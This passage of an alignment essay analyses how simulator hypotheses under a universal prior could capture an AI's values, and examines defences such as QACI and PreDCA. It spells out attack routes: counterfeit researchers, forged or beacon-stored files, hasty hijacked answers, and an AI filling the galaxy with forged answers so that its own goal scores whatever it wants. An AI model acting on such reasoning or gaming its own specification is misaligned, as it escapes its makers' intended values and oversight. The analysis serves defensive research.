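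If the proposal defines U₂ as the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself, and competition could use up all the potential gains. Bostrom would therefore count only AIs that no other AI had caused to exist. An alien AI could still gain by preventing rivals from arising, so he considers excluding any that our AI could have affected. He would also like to select AIs by origin, for example by favoring those that began as brain emulations if that made friendly values more likely. Filtering directly for human-friendly values would be better, but he thinks it looks very hard to program.

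A designer worried about capture needs similar filters to keep simulators out. Bostrom's design does limit what outsiders can gain. U₂ can't exceed 1, so with γ = 0.1 the AI would never give up more than about 9% of what it could achieve under U₁. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who captures a value pointer, because that attacker takes over U₁ itself. Bostrom also mentions that a paperclip maximizer might ignore simulation hypotheses and so have no interest in trading with distant AIs. He treats this behavior as an obstacle to rescue, but defenders of a value pointer want it.

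### An attack or a correct belief

Wyeth long thought that "attack" was the wrong word. On this view, if proper reasoning with the universal prior leads to the conclusion that it is probably in a simulation, its users should take the idea seriously too, and considering what the simulators might do isn't a mistake. Wyeth partly changed position in a 2025 post because the universal prior does not assume that a computer is running it, and so treats this unsurprising fact as something that needs explaining.

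Wyeth compares this to an argument for God addressed to someone who thinks minds are separate from matter. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a conscious being instead of a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made you and takes a personal interest in you, and you should find out what He wants. Wyeth used to think the prior would give such reasoning little weight because it is needlessly complicated, but now thinks the prior gives it more weight than people might, and that this flaw benefits attackers.

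Kosoy doesn't think the problem is specific to the universal prior. In her review of Xu's essay, she tells a story in which seven wizards summon a being called the Holy One to save their world. The summoning spell gives her a great desire to help whoever summoned her. She learns how to save the world easily but can't stop wondering why she is the Holy One instead of a wizard or a milkmaid. She works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate a world like this one from her point of view. She concludes that these simulators are her true summoners and sets out to fulfill their desires instead. According to Kosoy, this failure requires only a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to study possible civilizations, and hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, so each one needs a bridge rule.

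The skeptic replied that a human in this position would probably feel attached to the wizard standing there, not to the abstract idea of "my summoner". He also asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she thought about it long enough. If she would, then on reflection she is on the attackers' side. If she wouldn't, why would an AI that reasons at least as well believe it?

Kosoy answered that the attack depends on one's point of view. As with Matolcsi's Oracle and the farmer, simulators have a reason to imitate the Holy One's experiences but little reason to imitate a milkmaid's, so the same argument can convince the Holy One but not the milkmaid. She suspects that agents who described the world from outside, without bridge rules, would come to agree, but she hasn't proved it.

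Her answer makes it less important for designers to settle whether the AI's belief is correct. Even if the AI is justified in thinking it is simulated, its makers may be justified in thinking they aren't, and they would want it to act on their odds instead of its own. But to adopt their odds, the AI must first identify its makers, and in a simulation a fake human can report whatever odds suit the attacker.

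## Identifying humanity by description or by recorded data

Because "my makers" is indexical, a simulator can change whom it refers to. A designer could try to prevent this with a location-free anchor, which identifies the intended humans without mentioning the AI's own location. For example, "the humans near me" might become "the species that wrote these books and left these recordings". The copy of the AI in an attacker's simulation and the copy in the data center would then serve the same people, and an attacker would gain nothing by putting a counterfeit human at the terminal. This works only if the description fits the intended humans and nobody an attacker can create.

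### Descriptions and duplicates

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) examines how a speaker and a hearer manage to talk about the same object, and explains why it is difficult to identify an object by description. A description in general terms can fit more than one thing. Even a very long description fails to single out one object if a distant part of the universe contains a perfect copy of everything here, which is known as massive reduplication. *Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout on Strawson, uses the composer Gustav Mahler as an example. Somebody on Jupiter might also be an Austrian composer who wrote a Sixth Symphony, married an Alma Mahler and died in 1911.

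Strawson's solution is to point at something. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, explains that we fix a reference point and some directions by pointing at what is in front of us, and everything else in space and time then has a unique relation to that point. "The composer of the music playing in this room" therefore refers to one person, even if the same music is playing on a duplicate planet.

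An AI that may be in a simulation can't safely identify humanity by pointing to something, because an attacker may have made everything it can point to, and the AI would risk serving the simulator. Relying on a description alone isn't safe either, since a duplicate of humanity could match it.

The designers' task is easier than Strawson's in one way. Strawson wanted to know how we refer to one individual and not to its double, but the designers don't need to exclude a perfect double of humanity, because it would be as harmless to consult as a faithful simulation. The danger comes from imperfect duplicates that fit the description but want something else. Adding detail to the description excludes them only if it captures how their values differ from humanity's, which the designers can't write down. Bayne also reports Strawson's point that a more detailed description is more likely to fit nothing.

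Some descriptions rule out duplicates by their form. Strawson's example is "the first dog born at sea", which can't fit two dogs unless there was a tie. He argued that if we can't connect such a description to any place or time, only general probability gives us reason to think it fits anything. That is a serious handicap in conversation, but an AI with a prior over possible worlds can use general probabilities. QACI, the most detailed proposal for a location-free anchor, uses descriptions of this kind.

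### Acting on a description

A description that mentions no speaker may still not be enough to act on. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If he had seen himself in a mirror and thought "he is making a mess", the belief would have been about the right man, but Perry would have kept trying to catch him.

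In another of Perry's examples, closer to the AI's position, a man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside a lake. He knows the best route out from every lake in the area, but he doesn't move until he believes "this is the Mt. Tallac trail". Two lost hikers could agree about every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

Similarly, an AI might have a perfect description of the humans it serves and know exactly what they want, without knowing which machine it is or what its outputs will affect. The anchor makes the goal independent of the AI's location, but the AI still has to connect the goal to its own actions. If it believes it is in a simulation, it may try to please the simulators on the humans' behalf.

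This remaining problem is easier than capture because the same human values now apply under both hypotheses. The updateless argument from stakes depends on this condition, which a pointer to "my makers" could not guarantee.

Philosophers dispute whether action requires indexical beliefs. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent can often act without taking account of the relation between an indexical and its referent. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in 2013 and called the entire topic an illusion, according to *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. Perry maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are some. A designer may not need to settle this dispute. Perry's own solution distinguishes what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it, and the state is what leads to action. An updateless AI could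 have a location-free goal while its machinery connects the goal to action, since it returns the best output for its input wherever that input occurs.

### Specifying one person with data

Designers can use recordings instead of a verbal description. They collect a large amount of data about one person and define "the person" as the simplest program that reproduces that data, a definition that doesn't mention the AI.

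Christiano examined such definitions in the 2011 post where he warned that the simplest program may describe the whole universe. The post also describes two hazards that involve deliberate interference. If somebody with far more computing power is simulating the person, they can control the results of the experiment by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. The agent whose behavior is recorded may also realize that others will use its behavior as a specification, and act to influence them. Changing the measure of simplicity might remove some of the hazards, but there seemed to be no general solution.

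A few months later, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed a complete goal for an AI. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that would find them. Christiano defines the goal using H, a mathematical model of one human brain, and T, an imaginary environment where H can use a computer of unlimited power. H is found by searching for a program that explains brain-imaging data or the person's recorded responses in a sealed room. In T, H can think for as long as necessary, create colleagues and simulate whole societies before it outputs the number that the AI tries to maximize.

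The AI only has to make good guesses about the result of this process, much as a person can guess that H would disapprove of torture. It never has to run the process itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is precise although nobody can calculate it. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

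A simulator who controls the AI's surroundings can't change this goal, because the recordings and the definition are the same everywhere. But the simulator can try to capture H through the person's recordings instead of the AI's observations. The search for the simplest program uses a prior like the universal prior, so it might choose a program whose inhabitants reproduce the recordings at an easily described place over one that models the real person. All of H's reflection happens after the recordings end, so the recordings can't be used to check what a program will do during that reflection.

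This still gives the designers some advantage, because they choose the data and attackers who want to fit it must obtain or reproduce it. In the discussion of the proposal, Christiano also worried that an AI that assumes a universal distribution over environments might come to believe it is in a simulation with perverse owners, and draw very different conclusions about what to do. He expected a properly formulated UDT to avoid this.

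A goal can be well defined and still be useless to the AI. One participant imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would include a procedure for recovering the data by trying every possibility. It would pick out the same H, and humans could still say that H would probably oppose torture, but the AI could not work this out from the definition alone. The participant suspected that raw brain images might be nearly as opaque to an AI with modest computing power. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models that humans already have of each other, or ask them. Either way, it would have to consult the humans around it, whom an attacker may have replaced.

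H's wishes may also be indexical. Another participant asked what would happen if people's true values turned out to be largely selfish. Simulated people who discovered this would direct the AI to benefit themselves rather than the biological humans who built it. When a copy says "I want to live a long time," "I" refers to the copy rather than the original person, as Perry's examples suggest.

H would also know that its situation was hypothetical, since nobody in the ordinary world has an unlimited computer. Christiano said that being in such a situation would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. He later preferred a definition based on questions about people living in the real world under their AI's protection, ideally people who couldn't tell they were part of a definition. Their reactions should be easier to predict. But "the people my actions will affect"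 is indexical, so the simulation problem could return.

### How QACI locates a question and an answer

QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which Leake and Persson formalized at the alignment organization Orthogonal, uses recorded data to locate an event instead of a brain. Somebody stores a long string of bits on a computer, and the AI's goal depends on what people would have written in reply if the string had been a question.

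Suppose researchers save a random file q on a lab laptop at noon on Monday. They also save two large collections of data that describe their surroundings, one made before q (μ₁) and one made after q but before they start the AI (μ₂). They give the AI all three as fixed inputs. The AI then chooses one action, and the formula gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1.

The calculation starts with a world hypothesis, which consists of an initial state and rules for how the world develops. In each such world, the formula looks for the three files. To locate a file, it uses a pair of programs. The first, f, takes a complete state of the world and separates it into the file and everything else. The second, g, puts the two back together, and can insert a different file of the same length. The pair counts as a location only if f can read back whatever g inserts, for every possible replacement.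 Simplified, the weight of a location is

K(f, g) · δ(ω) · s / (t_f + t_g)

where K is larger for simpler pairs, δ(ω) is larger for world-states ω that come sooner, s measures how much of its past the altered world shares with the original, and t_f and t_g are the running times of the two programs.

Once the formula has located q, it replaces the random bits with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the same length. In this counterfactual world, the researchers open the file, read the request and work on an answer, perhaps for a week. They write the answer in a formal language, sign it and save it as a file the same length as q. The formula then locates the signed file later in this counterfactual world and evaluates its contents as mathematics. The result should be a function that scores the AI's actions.

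The researchers don't have to finish their reflection in a week, because their answer can be a program that asks the lab further questions at noon on that same Monday, each time with a new file in place of q. One group might summarize its progress and pass the problem to a fresh copy of the lab, so a very long investigation could proceed a week at a time.

Finally, the formula combines the scores from all world hypotheses and locations, weighting each by how well it fits. It adjusts the weights so that a location of the question doesn't count for less just because its answers are hard to find. Leake and Persson suggest averaging the scores, or perhaps a bargaining rule that makes threats between scoring functions less effective.

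This formula locates files and makes no reference to humans. The designers rely on the fact that, in our world, the intended people are the ones who would find the question. A replica run by an attacker satisfies the formula equally well if the right files appear in the right order.

### What the safeguards are for

A file can be mislocated in two ways, which an early sketch of the scheme calls naive and adversarial. In a naive mislocation, the programs read something meaningless, and inserting a question produces garbage. In an adversarial one, an agent has arranged the world so that the formula finds the agent's files. The agent might be an alien civilization, or the AI itself trying to make its job easier. After launch, the AI could fill the galaxy with copies of q, each followed by an answer that gives the highest score to whatever the AI wants to do.

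Ordering in time is meant to exclude these many forgeries. The early sketch proposed finding the first instance of the AI and considering only questions and answers before it, so that nothing the AI did later would count. Here "the first" excludes duplicates as it does in Strawson's example. In the formal version, q must come after the marker μ₁ and before the marker μ₂. The answer must come after the question, but no explicit rule requires the answer to come before the AI's launch.

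An attacker can satisfy the ordering rule by forging all three files in sequence. Leake and Persson therefore have each pair of programs accept only the nearest world-state in which the pair finds the file. If an attacker copies the laptop's files a century later in the same format, a program that can read both the originals and the copies finds the originals first.

States further in the future also get less weight. In the version of physics that Leake and Persson sketch, the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so doubling the delay reduces it by two bits. If the real q comes an hour after μ₁ and a forged q comes a billion years after it, the forgery gets about 86 bits less weight. But an attacker who also forges μ₁ can put it an hour before the forged q. The extra billion years then matters only relative to the age of the universe, and reduces the weight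 by about one bit at most.

The running-time penalty keeps f and g from running an attacker's simulation themselves. Without it, a short program could ignore the laptop, simulate an entire civilization and read a file from that simulation. The penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, as in Levin's measure. It applies only to the two locating programs, so computation in the world hypothesis is penalized only through the weight on later states.

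Without the comparison of pasts, g could insert the question by producing an entirely different world where a hostile agent is waiting to reply. The comparison favors a g that changes the bits of the file and leaves the preceding history almost untouched. If q came from quantum randomness, this could mean moving to a branch of the same history in which the random bits came out differently.

The proposal uses a cryptographic signature to identify the answer. The AI has a copy of the question, q, so the formula can look for exactly those bits, but nobody knows in advance what the researchers would write in reply. Without a signature, any stretch of memory of the right length could count as an answer. The signature is a hash of the answer and the question together, and Leake and Persson set its length at 2^31 bits, or about 270 megabytes. Random data will practically never contain a correct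 one.

Calculating the hash also has to take a lot of computation. Suppose f reads an empty part of a disk and flips the bits according to a fixed pattern, which turns the zeros into a correctly signed answer that nobody wrote. f can still read back anything g inserts, so it passes the test for a location. But it has to calculate the hash to produce the pattern. If this takes 10^18 steps, which a thousand processors might manage in twelve days at a billion steps per second each, f loses about 60 bits.

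Sixty bits is not much protection if the simplest honest program for reading a laptop is hundreds of bits longer than the program that makes up an answer. Using a slower hash adds little, because the protection grows only with the logarithm of the time needed to compute it, and the researchers must be able to compute it too. Leake and Persson hope for a formal definition that could be used to check that none of f, g and the AI is computing the hash, but they don't have one.

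The signature also doesn't identify its author. Producing an ordinary digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone who knows the question and has enough computing power can produce this one. It is evidence only that somebody did a lot of calculation, and an attacker who can simulate planets could do that too.

### Simulations, zoos and compact reasoners

QACI gives later states less weight, which acts as a speed prior. If a full simulation takes 2^60 times as many steps as W to reach the same files, its weight falls by at least the square of that factor, or 120 bits. That would be far more than enough to reverse the 20-bit lead in the running example. Attackers in a small, quickly computed universe could avoid most of this penalty, as they could with other speed priors.

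A zoo of replica planets is harder to exclude. Requiring a random file of more than two billion bits doesn't rule out the replicas, because the original lab was equally unlikely to produce that file. In the physics that Leake and Persson assume, all outcomes of random events exist with different weights. The real lab and each replica have the same tiny share of outcomes in which the file is exactly q, so the improbability cancels out when the formula compares them. The aliens don't need to know q, because they let each planet develop naturally and have their nanobots influence what the researchers write after a readable question appears.

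The nearest-match rule does little here because it compares the places that one reading program can find, and a program that includes one planet's coordinates finds only that planet. A trillion replicas therefore keep their advantage of about 40 bits over one natural Earth, unless they are much later or harder to describe.

A compact reasoning program can itself be a world hypothesis. Leake and Persson use a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized quantum computer that can run any quantum algorithm, to make sure that real physics is among the possibilities. This also admits a world that contains only a reasoning program and its memory. If the program writes the three files in order and produces a signed response to the inserted question, that world satisfies the formula. The random bits count against this hypothesis as they do against every other, but it doesn't have to contain any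 researchers.

### An attacker that holds Earth's data

Distinctive data gives more protection against attackers who don't have it, but some attackers would have it. One could arise in a course of Earth's history that matches ours until the AI starts and then goes badly, because the AI or somebody who controls it seizes power. This attacker has q, μ₁ and μ₂ from the first day, because the AI received them as inputs. It may also have brain scans of the researchers. Its world has the same physics and the same past as ours, and the correct world hypothesis includes that future as one possibility.

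Such an attacker could rebuild the lab with perfect copies of the files. It can copy q as often as it likes, whereas a zoo planet has to produce q by chance. With the scans, it could fill the lab with counterfeit researchers who behave like the originals in every test but write the attacker's answer when the question appears.

If the attacker stores the files in the same format as the laptop, a program that can read both will choose the originals because they come first. The attacker can avoid this comparison by using a format that is much easier to find, such as a pattern of enormous beacons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest program for reading the laptop takes 3,000 bits to describe and the simplest for reading the beacons takes 500. The second program can't read the laptop, so the beacons are its nearest match. The delay would have to add 2,500 bits to cancel the difference,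 but a delay of a billion years adds only about one. Christiano had made the same point to Cohen about cameras.

Brain scans would also help someone attack the 2012 proposal. Any scan has limited resolution, so the attacker could build a brain that matches the scan but differs in finer details that affect its values. If this brain is easier to locate or describe than the real brain, it becomes H. Better scans leave less room for this, but an attacker who obtains them could also imitate the person more accurately.

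Designers could keep the data secret, but they must give it to the AI, which is one of the most likely attackers. If they erased the data before launch, the AI could not use it to locate anything.

An attacker could also appear during the interval. History can continue in many ways after the counterfactual question is in place, and the formula includes signed answers from all of them. Suppose the researchers normally take a week, but in one continuation out of a thousand, somebody seizes the lab and signs an answer within an hour. A week is 168 times as long as an hour, so each hasty answer gets 168², or about 28,000, times as much weight as an honest one. In total, the hostile answers outweigh the honest ones by about 28 to one. A computationally demanding hash reduces this advantage if it prevents anyone from signing for several days, but an attacker with more computers could still finish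 first.

### What QACI takes for granted

The scheme assumes that the physical world is a quantum computation with countably many possible states and a definite sequence of steps. Leake and Persson chose a sketch of physics that they hope gives our own world-state a non-negligible weight. If real physics doesn't fit this framework, the formula will find the best imitation that does, which may be a world somebody built for the formula to find.

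This approach also relies on causal order. Requiring that the lab made q after μ₁ and before μ₂ makes sense within one history, but an attacker's computer can calculate the parts of a simulated history in a different order from the one its inhabitants experience. It could work out the researchers' answer first and produce the question later, or save all the files in advance and reveal them in whatever order the rules require. And if the attackers live in another universe, neither world comes before the other, so "the first instance of the AI" picks out one instance in each world.

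Leake and Persson say they are for now merely relying on μ₁ and μ₂ being distinctive enough to be unique. They considered making the two collections open-ended, so the AI could retrieve more information about the world from the internet when needed. This would help distinguish nearby alternatives, but it would also let an attacker who controls the AI's connection influence the data that identifies the humans, so the identification would again depend on the AI's surroundings.

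The counterfactual may change the people being consulted. Researchers who open a file of random bits and find an English sentence will know at once that they are almost certainly in the counterfactual. They may come to care more about people in hypotheticals than about the world where the AI will act, as Christiano thought he might. Backups are a smaller problem. If a second disk still holds the original q, the researchers will find that the copies disagree and may spend the week looking for a fault.

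Leake and Persson are unsure about captured simulations. They considered having the answer define a utility function over outcomes instead of a score for each action, because the AI might then reason that it can't steer much of the future from inside a "hijacked" simulation. This is the argument from stakes again, but they didn't see how to make it work or whether it would help much. They also considered locating the AI's own code or its chosen action, to tie the files more closely to the AI, but doubted that this would address the failures that worried them. They say their formalization has most of the critical details in place. The missing details include the definition of the expensive hash and the choice of how to combine scores, and they don't seem to have published a later version that supplies them.

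## Finding the AI's makers from an outside view of the world

In the running example, our universe takes 150 bits to describe and the attackers' takes 170, so S leads W only because S has a shorter bridge rule. Kosoy thinks simulator hypotheses generally get their advantage from bridge rules, and concludes that a robust defense will probably have to avoid using bridge rules. An AI built this way would describe the world from outside and then look for itself and its makers in that description.

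### What a bridge rule costs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel call an AI "Cartesian" if its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, with a sharp line between the AI and everything else. Such an AI needs bridge rules that connect the laws of physics to the pixels of its camera, and its commands to the motion of its motors. Kosoy and Appel expect these rules to take more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

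One objection is that the AI incurs this penalty only once, because it will learn the right bridge rule after a limited number of mistakes. They reply that data quickly eliminate hypotheses that predict badly but are slow to separate the few that predict well. A simulator hypothesis that predicts well and starts 500 bits ahead still has odds of about 10^150 to one in its favor when the important decision arrives.

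Bridge rules also let a hypothesis predict a sudden change without becoming much more complex. "Everything behaves differently once the camera goes black" adds few bits to a hypothesis about pixels, because an all-black image is easy to describe. The same claim about physics would be very complicated, because the camera is an intricate arrangement of atoms with no special place in nature. Kosoy and Appel give the example of throwing a towel over a camera, which should not change the laws of physics.

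The comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* include an early fix, which lets hypotheses refer to the AI's source code using few bits. If finding the running code takes 30 bits in either world (another invented number), W needs 180 bits and S needs 200, so W leads by 20. If the designers also supplied a model of our physics that took 10 bits to use, W would need only 40 bits, while S would still need 200 if the attackers' universe had different physics. But if the supplied model were wrong, W would need extra bits to correct it.

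The repair relies on the AI identifying where its code is running, but nobody had defined what it means for a physical system to run code. Under a sufficiently contrived rule for interpreting physical states as computation, even the atoms in a rock run the AI's code.

### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to supply the definition. Each hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about which state the universe is in and what every program outputs. A program's output is a matter of mathematics, but no AI can run every program, so it can be unsure about outputs the way most people are unsure about the hundredth digit of pi. The beliefs about physics and about programs are connected. For instance, the AI may believe that if a certain chess program outputs "resign", a screen in a tournament hall will show "resign".

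Roughly, a program is running in a universe if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the AI doesn't know which. A lamp has a 90% chance of being on if the output is 0 and a 30% chance if it is 1. The two cases share a 30% chance that the lamp is on and a 10% chance that it is off. The AI can therefore attribute at most 40% of the probability to a world that doesn't depend on the program, so the probability that the program is running is at least 60%. The bridge transform generalizes this calculation by extending the AI's joint belief to include which facts about computations are present in the physical world.

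The test can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on the program.

An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian uses, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. This allows for questions to which the AI can't assign a probability. In a comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that the theory needs this kind of uncertainty because, with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running, just as the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes.

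The AI can find itself in such a hypothesis without a bridge rule. It checks whether its own code is running, and on which histories of observations and actions. The code may be running nowhere, in one place or in many. A hypothesis that makes the AI's existence likely has more influence on its choices, whereas a Cartesian AI takes its own existence for granted. Hypotheses that contain too many copies usually have little influence, because if the AI's code runs on every possible history, its choices don't change what happens. This gives some protection against "giant" universes that perform every computation.

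The decision rule is close to updateless decision theory (UDT), but Kosoy and Appel restrict what the AI takes responsibility for. Under UDT, the AI's policy also governs copies that somebody has given fake memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI can't learn if it has to allow for fake memories, because learning requires trusting one's own memory. Their AI is responsible for its response to a history only if its code really ran on every earlier stage of that history.

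### Values without a bridge rule

Defining the AI's values can reintroduce a bridge rule. People care about friends, homes and diamonds, not quantum fields, so a designer might attach to each hypothesis a translation from its physics into everyday terms. But attackers could then imprint a picture of our world on whatever part of their universe is easiest to translate, and S would regain its advantage. Kosoy and Appel therefore define value in terms of computations instead of physical objects. A diamond maximizer would care whether the universe runs the computation of a physical history that contains diamonds. Similarly, a person is a program that the universe may or may not be running.

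They say that attackers can still target such an AI, but that without the advantage from bridge rules, the attackers' hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely. This should allow "consensus" algorithms, such as one that acts only where all the leading hypotheses agree. However, W's 20-bit lead in the example depends on a natural simplicity prior for these hypotheses, which they haven't yet defined.

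Participants in the discussion of Xu's essay disagreed about whether the lead would be large enough. One pointed out that consensus methods fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so W has to come within about 30 bits of them. This participant doubted that removing bridge rules would bring W that close, because attackers also gain by concentrating on influential decisions. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one doesn't. The first participant added that an AI that learned its values by observing a human would be vulnerable with or without bridge rules.

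An AI might also learn the outside view without being built for it. Kosoy suggests that humans did this when they stopped putting Earth at the center of the universe. In a Cartesian AI, though, the hypothesis that does the learning would be an agent with its own goals, and she says this might replace one danger with a worse one.

### PreDCA step by step

The year after the article appeared, Kosoy devised PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which uses the theory to build a value pointer. For each hypothesis, the AI looks for the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It discards the hypothesis if any of them looks like an attacker, and otherwise serves the humans among them.

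Let G be the AI's program and H another agent in the world that the hypothesis describes. H is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy that would have prevented G's code from ever running. The person who starts the AI is a precursor, because she could have left it off. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable is also a precursor, as are distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so the AI can't create an easily satisfied being and count it as its maker.

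The definition can miss the most obvious makers, those who were certain to act. If a hypothesis includes the claim that H builds the AI, supposing that H didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis, so there is nothing to evaluate. Deterministic physics alone doesn't cause this, because the AI can know the physics exactly and still be unsure what H's program outputs. Kosoy thinks that hypotheses that include such a claim may be too long to matter. She also suggests testing H in vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open, provided they are not much more complex to describe.

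**Classification.** The AI sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. Humans should be benign. Nonhuman agents in the AI's real past, such as animals and earlier AIs, should be irrelevant. Kosoy requires only that most simulator hypotheses, by weight, contain at least one precursor that the AI classifies as malign. The evidence would include a rough model of human neuroscience, whatever people know about other AIs, the computing power available to the agent and its intelligence, for which the theory has a measure:

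g = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own, by the agent's values)

If one random policy in a million does as well as the agent's, g is about 20. Anyone who can simulate planets should have a very high g.

**Assistance.** The AI discards every hypothesis with a malign precursor. In the rest, it works out what the benign precursors value. A utility function U gets a weight proportional to

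2^(−K(U)) / (the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the person's, by U)

where K(U) is the length of U's shortest description. Suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee a hundred times in a row. "Likes tea" might take 20 bits to describe, and only one random sequence of choices in 2^100 does as well, so its weight is 2^80. A function that lists the hundred choices and approves of exactly those fits equally well but takes about 100 bits, so its weight is about 1.

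A commenter noticed that this safeguard can fail once the record contains more choices than there are bits in a description of the person's brain. The winning function may then be "act exactly as this brain would", which would teach the AI nothing about what the person was aiming at. This failure occurs when random policies are uniformly random sequences of actions. Kosoy and Appel recommend a prior that favors simple policies instead. Under that prior, a policy that copies the brain has a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the brain's description. This cancels the numerator and leaves the useless function with a weight near 1.

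The AI then combines the utility functions, first across people and then across hypotheses. Combining them across hypotheses requires the same kind of normalization that causes trouble for an updateless AI, but if the filter has removed the attackers, the AI only has to compare humans with humans. In Kosoy's alternative, each hypothesis votes on policies with its own weight, and the AI picks at random from a mixture of policies that no other policy would beat on average.

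Because the AI uses only what the precursors did before it existed, it can't make its task easier by changing them. A reader asked whether somebody could erase or forge the evidence of the precursors' past. Someone replied that the AI would reconstruct the whole past from its model of the world, and that forgery leaves traces. The reader wondered whether the traces would be enough, for example after a large explosion, and nobody offered a bound.

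### The procedure applied to W and S

In the running example, the AI looks for precursors in both worlds.

| World | Agent | How it could have prevented the AI | Intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The researcher who starts the AI | Leaving it off | Benign |
| W | Her late grandmother | Having no children | Benign |
| W | The laboratory's cat | Chewing through the cable | Irrelevant |
| W | An older AI that wrote some of the code | Writing something else | Irrelevant |
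| S | The counterfeit researcher | Leaving the AI off | Benign, if the imitation is good |
| S | The attacker | Never running the simulation | Malign |

S contains a malign precursor, so the AI discards it and serves the people in W. The filter only needs to recognize the attacker running the simulation, who by definition could have chosen not to run it. It doesn't need to expose the counterfeit researcher, who may be a flawless imitation.

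The filter could also discard W. In Kosoy's outline, it rejects a hypothesis if some precursor is definitely neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI. If the real universe contains a distant civilization that could have reached Earth but didn't, that civilization would be such a precursor. To keep W and reject S, the classifier would have to label this civilization irrelevant and an equally powerful one in S malign, so it can't rely on intelligence and computing power alone.

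Even a few missed simulator hypotheses could matter. Suppose simulator hypotheses together have a thousand times the weight of W after the bridge rules are gone. A classifier that rejects 99.9% of that weight leaves the AI with even odds between W and the remaining simulator hypotheses. Attackers who understand the classifier will also try to resemble whatever it lets through, so that 0.1% is not a random sample.

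The wording of the definition matters a great deal if aliens build physical replicas of Earth. If the real Earth and a trillion replicas are in one universe, a single hypothesis describes them all, so the aliens gain nothing from the number of replicas. If the researcher on each planet is running the same program, a different output from that program would have kept the AI from existing anywhere. This makes her a precursor, but the aliens don't qualify because the AI would have run on the real Earth without them. The AI then serves her real values.

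But suppose the aliens changed the replica researchers slightly before launch and still got them to run exactly the same AI. Then neither version of the researcher alone could have prevented the AI from existing, since its code would still have run on the other planets. Read literally, the definition then gives the AI no maker. Attackers in S could exploit the same gap if two independent groups ran the simulation and neither could stop the other. Neither group would be a precursor, so the filter would reject nobody. A better definition might be based on which coalitions of agents could have prevented the AI, but a large enough coalition of bystanders could have prevented almost anything.

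### Picking out the user by causal closeness

The agents who could have prevented an AI from existing include nearly everyone who ever lived and perhaps some of humanity's evolutionary ancestors. Designers who want the AI to help the person in front of it need a narrower test. Kosoy proposes one based on how quickly influence can travel from the AI to an agent and back.

We can test whether the AI can influence H by imagining that the AI acts at random for a while and measuring how much information H's observations carry about those actions. Swapping their roles tests whether H can influence the AI. An agent is close if the AI's first outputs can reach it and its responses can reach the AI soon afterwards. This loop takes seconds for someone reading and replying at the terminal, but at least twenty years for a civilization ten light-years away. In the original version, the user is the precursor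 with the shortest loop, and if several agents have similar loops, the AI chooses the one that exchanges the most information with it.

The target is therefore still the makers of this particular AI. W and S describe universes without marking any place as "here", but the target still depends partly on the AI's location, because "could have prevented G" and "is close to G" are both relations to the AI's own code. QACI avoids this by looking for files, but it can't recognize a simulation by who is running it.

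This test also measures time by the AI's clock. An attacker can pause the simulation between two of the AI's steps, think for a thousand years and respond at the next step, which by that clock is faster than any human at a keyboard could respond. Kosoy acknowledged that a malign simulation might be "somehow cleverly arranged" to make the attacker the user, so she didn't think this test made the classifier unnecessary.

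She later changed the test so that every agent whose loop is shorter than a fixed threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. The pausing attacker and the person at the terminal both have loops shorter than the threshold, so the AI finds two users and discards S. This is still a filter, but it is simpler because it doesn't require a definition of a human.

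An attacker can respond by giving up control of the simulation, for instance by running it on machines it has made itself unable to interrupt. The counterfeit human is then the only user. PreDCA scores a person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never came up, so a counterfeit whose recorded behavior is perfectly human can still have the attacker's utility function. The threshold can't exclude this case, so the AI would have to recognize the attacker as a malign precursor or have some reason not to believe in the counterfeit.

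### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy thinks there may be such a reason, and that it could make filters unnecessary. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and know each other's current probabilities can't agree to disagree. She conjectures a similar theorem for physicalist agents. Two of them would come to have compatible beliefs if they

- live in the same physical universe
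- are so closely connected that each can see what the other sees
- have no privileged location in that universe
- start from similar priors
- and, possibly, have similar utility functions.

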